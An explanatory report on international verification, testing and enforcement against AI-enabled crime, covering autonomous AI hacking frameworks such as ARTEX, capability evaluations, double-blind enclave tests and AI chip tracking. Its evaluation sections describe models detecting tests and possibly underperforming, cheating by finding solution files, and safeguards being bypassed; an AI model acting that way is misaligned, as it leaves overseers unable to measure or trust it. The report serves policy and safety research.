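# International verification, common standards and enforcement against AI-enabled crime and security threats

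## AI-enabled crime and security threats, and what each kind of check can do

International verification and enforcement for artificial intelligence (AI) covers how countries could check what AI systems can do, check whether the companies and governments that build them keep agreed rules, and act when someone breaks those rules. Most of these arrangements are still proposals. They respond to the fact that AI-enabled crime can span several countries. A company in one country might train a model on chips from a second, a criminal in a third might use the model, and the victim might live in a fourth. Police, regulators and arms-control inspectors have methods for parts of this problem, but they built those methods for different opponents. A method that works on a company with a headquarters and a data centre may do nothing to stop a fraudster with a laptop.

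### Basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the program that uses them. In *training*, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch. *Inference* is any later use of the model, such as answering a question or looking for weaknesses in a website. Both require computing power, or *compute*, which engineers count in chips or in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

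Training a large AI model takes far more computation than using it, which is called inference. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, some fifty billion times less. One person's use of the finished model doesn't require the building full of chips and matching power supply that training at that scale does.

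A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, then run or alter on their own machines, where the developer cannot control its use.

*Verification* means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreed rule. The party being checked is the *prover*, and the party that checks is the *verifier*. If a government promised not to train models above a certain size, it would be the prover, and the foreign inspectors who looked at its data centres would be the verifiers. Verification in this sense doesn't cover most criminals, because they haven't agreed to any such rule.

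### Four kinds of threat

Cyberattack is the threat with the most evidence. On 22 October 2026 the European Commission detected an attack on its systems. Martin (2026) reported in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that it disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. A Commission spokesman described an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but named neither the tool nor a motive. Politico reported that the EU's computer emergency team had recognised the tool as ARTEX, an open-source program that first appeared in July 2026 and uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses automatically. Investigators found no sign of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

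In fraud and impersonation, criminals use AI to fake the voice, face or messages of someone the victim trusts. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to fraudsters after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fake.

Offenders also use image generators to make child sexual abuse material, sometimes from photographs of real children. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in a Danish-led operation across 19 countries. Police accused the main suspect, a Danish man, of running a website where users made a token payment to see images he had made with AI. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation harder.

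For chemical and biological weapons, the documented example is a company's decision about a model rather than an attack. In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make such a weapon. The evidence for this risk has to come from tests, because waiting for attacks would defeat the purpose of preventing them.

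None of these crimes began with AI. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK government's technical authority on cyberattacks, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), forecasts that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, which include ARTEX, let an AI model plan and carry out a long series of steps with little supervision. Security testers wrote them to probe their clients' defences with permission. Attackers pair them with cheap open models or with commercial models they access through illegal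 resellers.

The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but noted that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, at least until someone designs a quieter one. These findings are less alarming than the headlines suggested, but they do mean that attackers now reach organisations that had left old flaws unrepaired without consequence.

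CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes an attack that took little skill. The attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the AI to find a way in, without telling it which services to examine or how to look. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's system handled database queries. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that many attackers rely on older open models whose safeguards "are easy to overcome". However, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports the view of Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, that attackers who rely on AI make many mistakes and have shown little sign of greater sophistication. Both analysts can be right, because a clumsy attack is still worth launching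 if it takes almost no effort.

The most striking official numbers come from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Its summary of recent data breaches through unauthorised access, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), lists 166 reports in April, 163 in May and 185 in June. The number then rose every month, to 303 in September, and reached 830 in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 reports a day, compared with 10 a day in September and fewer than 6 in spring. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the whole of the previous fiscal year.

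The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. (A presidential order now requires the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The bureau did not say how many incidents there were and, as Skinner noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), did not name any culprits or announce any arrests.

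### AI's share of the attacks

The Japanese curve is not a reliable measure of AI-enabled crime. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) comes close to treating it as one by stating that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but the regulator's own summary does not mention AI. The regulator's figures are preliminary and exclude finance and telecommunications. They count reports by the month they arrived, which may be later than the month of the break-in. When a contractor loses a client's data, both may report it, so one intrusion into a large supplier could produce a cluster of reports.

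AI's share of cyberattacks is the number of attacks in which AI played a substantial part, divided by the number of all attacks. The Japanese data bear on the second number. For the first, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public tracker of cases in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. By 17 November it held 289 cases since 2023, including 177 from 2026, and its compilers graded 146 of the 289 as confirmed. AI assisted a human in 197 cases and ran on its own in only 25. Dividing the tracker's count by the Japanese one would be meaningless, because the tracker counts published reports from anywhere in the world and most victims publish nothing.

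Even investigators with full access to a victim's systems often have to infer that AI took part. The FBI's list of signs includes bursts of very fast requests, quick correction of failed attempts, and the word "artex" in the label a visiting program uses to identify itself. An attacker can change that label in seconds, so records of AI-enabled attacks are likely to overrepresent careless users of well-known tools.

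Security companies' caseloads give a rough cross-check. Most of the 16 firms Reuters surveyed reported a dramatic rise in breaches in October, many of them by 30% to 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims in one day as it had from January to June. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the previous year, and Rapid7's count rose 41% while its severe incidents stayed level. Some caution is warranted because these firms sell help with attacks and so have an incentive to report a surge, though the firms that reported flat numbers had the same incentive.

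On 3 November, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. But three weeks later the NCSC dated its marked rise to September, perhaps because the reports took that long to arrive. Almost certainly, intrusions rose in October and AI agents carried out some of them. Nobody has measured how many would have happened anyway.

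### From a rule to a consequence

However much AI contributes to these threats, any cross-border response, from a treaty to a police request, needs, in order, a rule, a measurement, evidence that another country will accept, a finding that someone broke the rule, and a consequence.

Suppose two countries agree that no developer may release a model until outside testers have checked whether it can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Someone must first define "serious" and "unaided". Testers then run a *capability evaluation*, a structured test of what the model can do, in this case against practice targets. Officials in the other country will want evidence that the company released the same model that was tested, and that nobody made it look weaker for the test. The company will not want to hand over its parameters to provide that evidence. If the score is borderline, a regulator, a court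 or a joint panel must decide whether it amounts to a violation. Finally, the penalty, such as a fine or a loss of access to chips, must be enforceable against a company that may have no office in the country imposing it.

The whole chain fails if any one of its five links fails. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is invented, but the calculation is a good reason to distrust a proposal that puts all its effort into measurement.

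A rule covered the attack on the European Commission, since breaking into computers is a crime in most countries. Measurement seems to have worked, if the EU's emergency team did recognise ARTEX. But nobody has publicly identified the attacker, so there is no finding against anyone and no consequence. Tracing such people requires getting records quickly from hosting companies in several countries. The FBI attached a long list of suspicious internet addresses to its December warning, but cautioned that cloud providers may since have given some of them to innocent customers.

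A powerful country with leading AI developers and chip designers on its soil can do much of this alone. It can order tests before release and refuse to export chips. But it cannot enter a foreign data centre, seize records abroad or arrest a suspect whose government shelters him. Other countries also have good reason to doubt its judgments of its own companies. This is why people have proposed international bodies to fill some of these gaps.

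### Developers and states, and criminals

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to house the chips, all of which inspectors can look for. The government or large developer training the model also has a reason to sign an agreement if rivals accept the same limits, and something to lose by breaking it. Verification in the strict sense is therefore possible for frontier training, though difficult.

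A criminal group needs none of this. It can rent a model by the hour or download one, and it isn't party to any agreement. ARTEX illustrates how fast the tools spread. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the program disappeared from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, on 8 October. A search of the internet between 1 June and 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first turned up after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but taking down the original did not stop people from running copies.

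The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, so a state could keep every promise about training large models while its hackers carried out attacks with a free download. Checks on training would not detect those attacks. But some checks on companies affect criminals indirectly. A developer that tests a model and adds safeguards before release makes it harder for anyone who later rents the model to misuse it, and a provider that checks its customers' identities and monitors their use can cut off some criminals.

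The table matches each threat to the checks that could plausibly reach it.

| Threat | Checks on developers and states | Checks that reach criminals | What gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tests of hacking ability before release; tracking of chips and data centres | Customer checks and misuse monitoring by providers; shared warnings; police cooperation | Attackers who run downloaded models from countries that shelter them |
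| Fraud and impersonation | Very little, since small models are enough | Bank controls on payments; monitoring by voice and video services; police cooperation | Fakes made on a home computer, with money moved before the victim notices |
| Sexual abuse material | Safeguards in image generators; removal of abuse images from training data | Detection by online platforms; criminal law that matches across countries | Altered open-weight models that offenders run privately |
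| Chemical or biological weapons | Tests of weapons knowledge before release; safeguards; security against theft of the model | Customer checks by AI providers and by sellers of materials and synthetic DNA | A capable open-weight model in the hands of someone who already has the materials |

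## Testing what an AI model can do

Capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do, so that rules about dangerous abilities can be enforced. Using it for international verification takes five steps. The parties choose a dangerous task, the developer gives an evaluator access to the model, the evaluator draws out the model's full ability, and the evaluator scores it. Finally, someone has to show another government that the score can be trusted. Testers have years of practice at the first four steps, but only small pilots have so far produced evidence that might convince a suspicious foreign government.

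### From a dangerous task to a score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the nearest thing to an agreed international procedure. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union compare methods. Under its guidance, evaluators should first define exactly what they want to measure. "Hacking ability" is too vague, because finding a weakness in software and building a working attack on it are different skills. A tester might set a *capture-the-flag* puzzle, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string. A more realistic test is a *cyber range*, a simulated network on which the model must complete a whole chain of break-ins by itself.

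Biological tests can't be as realistic as cyber tests, because nobody can let a model help make a pathogen to see whether it works, so testers measure substitutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites research in which frontier models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. An *uplift study* measures how much better people do at a task with the model than others do without it. Testers in a cyber range can see whether an attack worked, but after a biological test, experts still have to judge how far a good protocol would take a novice towards a weapon. This is probably why developers tend to report that they "cannot rule out" serious help, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

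An evaluator's access to a model can be as shallow as a customer's, limited to typing questions and reading answers, or deep enough to inspect and adjust the model's parameters. Either way, the evaluator has to do *elicitation*, which means adjusting instructions, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. NAAIMES recommends splitting the test questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the set-up and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator who tunes and scores on the same questions may only have found instructions that happen to suit them. NAAIMES ranks using the same questions for both among the most common and consequential mistakes.

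Test results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Some tests measure how often a single attempt succeeds, while others measure whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would score 5% under the first rule and 56% under the second (1 − 0.95¹⁶), so two governments could report very different numbers for the same model without either making a mistake.

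The NAAIMES guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out uplift studies, attempts to break a model's safeguards, the interpretation of results and most of what is special to testing agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. Those are the parts a rule about cyberattacks or biological weapons would need most. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) puts agents next on the Network's list. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body.)

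### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all 60 of its attempts. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.049, so the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the upper limit after *n* attempts that all fail is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*.

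An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

| Attempts in the test, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
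| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

These are worst cases, and every row is also consistent with a true rate of zero. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. If a model lacks a skill that the target demands, more attempts won't help. The assumption is much more realistic for an attacker working through a long list of badly maintained websites. It fits biological weapons poorly, because every attempt needs a laboratory, materials and a lot of time.

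### How a score can mislead

A model looks safer than it is when a test fails to bring out its full abilities. In a joint test described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, faults in the practice machines affected two models on 13–40% of the hacking tasks they failed. The scores may therefore have understated what these two models could do, although the tasks could still be solved another way, which a more capable model would probably have found. One of the models also stopped work on many tasks long before it had used up its allowance of text.

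Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do, because a model that refuses to help scores zero. Yet Casper and Mindermann mention a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Some testers therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. This measures what a determined attacker might get, rather than what an ordinary customer gets with the safeguards on. With either version, the model may be able to do worse than anything the testers find.

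Test questions seen in training inflate a model's scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models. Models can also cheat during the test, for instance by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file left on the test machine. When the test measures a dangerous ability, an inflated score errs on the side of caution. But a developer that knows the questions could also train its model to do badly on them, so a verifier still has reason to keep them secret.

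Some models behave differently when their input contains signs of a test. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Apollo was studying how the model tends to behave, but tests could also miss an ability if a model underperforms whenever it detects that it is being tested. NAAIMES warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. This would complicate a treaty, because a model might underperform without anyone at the company intending it, and a foreign verifier could not tell from the low score whether the company had intended it.

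The tested model may also differ from the one in use, often for innocent reasons. A provider may store the parameters at lower precision to save memory, or misconfigure the software that runs them. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large gaps. This works for innocent differences, but not against a prover that submits a weaker version and publishes scores to match.

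### Proving which model was tested

Secure evaluation is meant to solve that problem while keeping the developer's parameters and the evaluator's questions private. It relies on an *enclave*, a sealed area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise the chip's signature.

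When the enclave starts, the chip computes a *hash* of the software inside, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the software. The chip signs this fingerprint, and both parties compare it with the fingerprint of public software that they have inspected or rebuilt themselves. If they match, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the totals and shuts down.

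The code that runs a commercial model is also a valuable secret, so Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code from the other. The enclave ensures that the hidden parts can call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a commercial frontier-class model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on two private question sets, one from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and one from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. This was an advance on the 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI, which used only public assets: an old model, GPT-2, and part of a public biology dataset (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). OpenMined, a non-profit,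 wrote the software for both tests.

An enclave still requires trust. Trask and colleagues write that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break its protection. In the pilot, Google's model ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depended mainly on the chip makers. Relying on them is reasonable for a safety benchmark, but a Chinese ministry checking an American model would be relying on American chip companies and might well refuse.

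The pilot also used fixed sets of prompts, whereas a cyber range needs a whole simulated network, which would probably have to run inside the sealed environment too. NAAIMES tells evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failed runs, because totals can hide refusals, bugs and cheating. Evaluators couldn't do this with an enclave that releases only totals.

Even a perfect enclave test proves only what ran in the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public register to connect the test with the model that customers use. The enclave publishes a signed record that links the model's hash to its score. Customers' questions also go to an enclave, which starts only if the model it has loaded matches the record. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the tested model.

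Their prototype worked, but slowly. It ran a compressed version of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens rather than $0.12. Most of the slowdown and extra cost came from not using graphics chips. The chips in the Google pilot have largely removed this problem, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5%. Model size is a harder limit, because the enclaves available in 2025 could not span several graphics chips, which the largest models require.

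Developers adjust their models often, and any change to the parameters changes the hash, so a treaty would have to specify which changes require a new test. The hash also doesn't cover the tools and instructions that a customer adds later, which can make a model considerably more capable.

These methods work now for a cooperative company and a modest model, but not yet for rival states. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, warns in its *Summary* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. The UK government is still asking industry for ways to verify that a system runs exactly the approved parameters, in a call for information titled *Secure AI infrastructure*.

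### What governments have tested together

The NAAIMES countries have run three joint exercises, mostly to find out whether their methods agree. In the first exercise, held in November 2024, the group, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tested a model on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and compared how differences in method affected the results. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes the second exercise, which looked at testing across languages.

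The third and largest exercise tested agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two models acted as agents and two more judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People then checked these judgments in their own languages.

According to UK AISI, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% of cases and the other on about 28%, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. If an agreement required a model to behave safely in half of all cases, a disagreement of that size could decide whether a country had broken it. The agents themselves behaved safely in only about 40% of cases in English. This was slightly more often than in other languages, though the difference didn't hold for every model and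 type of task. The best result in any language was about 57%. An earlier exercise with ordinary conversations had produced rates near 99%, but the models and topics differed, so the comparison is only rough.

In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two sets of hacking puzzles on two open models. They agreed to start with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied the settings separately. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's accuracy and barely affected the other's. A single international standard for such settings would therefore favour some models over others, and UK AISI suggests tuning them for each model before the full test.

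These exercises show that governments can test models together, at least when the governments are friendly and the models are not secret. The United States belongs to the Network but is not listed as a participant in the third exercise. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI, the US testing centre within the standards agency NIST, promised to keep using the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026).

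Countries are also making bilateral arrangements. On 12 November 2026, Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent under which UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice on testing and exchange knowledge of what advanced models can do. The ministers "committed to explore" this cooperation, and the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the text creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. The statement does not let either country require tests of the other's models. A more detailed memorandum is supposed to follow, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

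The 2026 Singapore Consensus has wider political reach, but it is also non-binding. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its evaluation priorities are harder cyber tests, studies of how much a model increases biological risks, with practical thresholds for unacceptable danger, tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and secure infrastructure for outside evaluators. Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals can share much of this research without losing much competitive advantage. They also write that better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, which is less time than most treaties take.

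### What outsiders could tell about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. Most governments, like other outsiders, couldn't test this serious claim by a foreign company about its own product. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is a good guide to what they could learn from public evidence.

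One index combines about fifteen sets of hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known weakness into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because the intervals overlap, the public data are stronger evidence of a jump in attack-building ability than of any particular lead over GPT-5.5.

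Epoch AI found good reasons why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Two versions of Mythos Preview shared the name, and the earlier one was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the older tests were also nearly *saturated*, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on the same problem in evaluations that were meant to last for years but "are saturated in months".

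UK AISI had access and could do better. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the newer version completed one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No other model had completed Cooling Tower in ten attempts, but ten failures are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. If Mythos Preview and one rival were equally able and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about one time in ten by chance. Failures by several other models strengthen the evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable, but ten attempts are still weak evidence for a finding that one country might have to defend to another.

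The evidence on finding weaknesses was much harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, was a tougher test. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Other users had mixed results. The security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false alarms across its products at first, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), though that figure covers several models.

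Settling the question would require running the old and new models on the same code with the same budget, which outsiders couldn't do. Epoch AI had to read some scores off published graphs, and it left the Cooling Tower result out of its index because UK AISI had not published the average. A foreign government in the same position could reasonably have concluded that the model was dangerous enough to prepare for, but it could not have shown whether Anthropic had crossed a precise limit.

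### Who may demand access, who pays and who sees the results

Evaluators currently get access to models mostly because developers allow it. The US government's framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced models is voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, August 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. News From The States (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that California and dozens of countries want audits to be mandatory. A national law can compel a company within the country's reach. A foreign government would have the same right only if the company's home country granted it, or if the company accepted testing as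 a condition of selling in that government's market.

An evaluator that relies on developers' fees is less independent, because it has a reason not to upset them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions are sensible but don't settle where the money should come from. Public budgets or a levy on developers would weaken the financial link between a company and its evaluator.

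Thorough tests are also expensive. Epoch AI used results from UK AISI's cyber ranges with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. At that rate, the 5,840 clean attempts in the last row of the table would take 584 billion tokens for one model on one task. Even a rich institute would have to settle for weaker evidence, and an agreement should probably specify in advance how weak that evidence can be.

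Detailed test results can help attackers as well as regulators. Criminals can learn from them which model to rent or steal for a certain kind of attack, and the instructions that drew out the ability may be even more useful to them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends publishing a test's purpose, method and uncertainty while withholding details that would enable misuse. For biological tests, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes sorting information into three levels: public, restricted to trusted experts, and private.

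Deciding what to share is harder between governments, since an ally's testing body may have worse security or different loyalties. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. But the withheld details may include the transcripts and settings that another government needs to judge whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. If that government receives only a pass or a fail, it has to trust the institute that ran the test.

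## Tracking AI chips and finding hidden data centres

A capability test covers only the models that a developer hands over. Most proposals for detecting whether a government is also training a model in secret focus on advanced AI chips, because training requires them and very few companies can make them. Code and data are harder to track because they are easy to copy and hide.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how narrow the AI chip supply chain is. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their high-bandwidth memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Inspectors could plausibly monitor all of these companies, and governments could shut down production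 in an emergency.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement that both want but neither trusts the other to keep. It covers three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and proving that a model evaluation is genuine. It assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Most of the technical tools would need years of development to withstand such an opponent, but inspectors with physical access could often do the same work sooner. On this view, the main obstacle is how much access governments will grant.

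The report recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so inspectors who started with buildings would waste most of their visits. Some data centres also house classified government networks, which states would not willingly open to foreign inspectors.

### From the factory to a known site

A country joining an agreement would first declare how many AI chips it has, where they are and who owns them. A registry would record each chip, and owners would update it after every sale or move. New chips would enter the registry at the factory, and inspectors would follow them through testing and packaging to a known data centre. There, inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the registry, and cameras would monitor the building between visits. Intelligence agencies would search for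 undeclared sites.

The first declaration would probably be the hardest, because millions of AI chips are already in use and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. They suggest gathering chips into fewer buildings, where companies could still own them and use them remotely.

Checking a declared site is much easier. If 1% of the chips on its list were missing, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But an operator with advance notice could borrow chips from another site for the day, which is why the cameras matter. Sampling also can't reveal chips that never entered the registry.

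### Location checks by ping

A chip could also report its own location. In a *ping-based* check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If a chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur replies to a server in that city within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. The operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Satellite navigation would be a poor substitute because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

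The check works only if the key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could install it in a device near the server, and that device would then answer for a chip in another country. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against a state that has physical access to them. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, switched off or smuggled.

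*Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining a central ping system with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It concludes that this would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

Estimates of the cost differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The two estimates probably cover different things, because sending people to look for chips that don't respond costs much more than running a few dozen servers.

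These tools are not equally ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment as usable now, and registries and software location checks as near-term. Tamper-resistant location hardware still needs research. For the most ambitious on-chip controls, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development, then another 4 years before enough chips have them. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case monitoring today's few factories would no longer be enough.

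### Why the search is likely to fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide the whole problem into three tasks:

- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition*: every new chip that matters goes to a monitored site.
- *Detecting hidden capacity*: verifiers find the existing chips that nobody declared.
- *Preventing escape from the control regime*: no monitored site breaks the rules.

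They then sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task. Their tables list 15 kinds of measure against escape, 11 for controlling acquisition and only 8 for finding hidden capacity. Two of the eight proposals include no way of finding hidden sites. Seven would keep a register of chip locations, but a register would miss any chips left out of declarations and delivery records.

Lowering the *compute threshold*, the amount of compute above which a rule applies, also affects the tasks differently. Inspectors at a monitored site can watch each chip (the next section covers the methods) and, as a last resort, cut the power. Production stays concentrated in a few factories whatever the threshold. The search for hidden data centres gets harder, because it has to find smaller sites among many more ordinary buildings. If governments had perfect control over new chips, they would need to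 search only once, when the agreement began.

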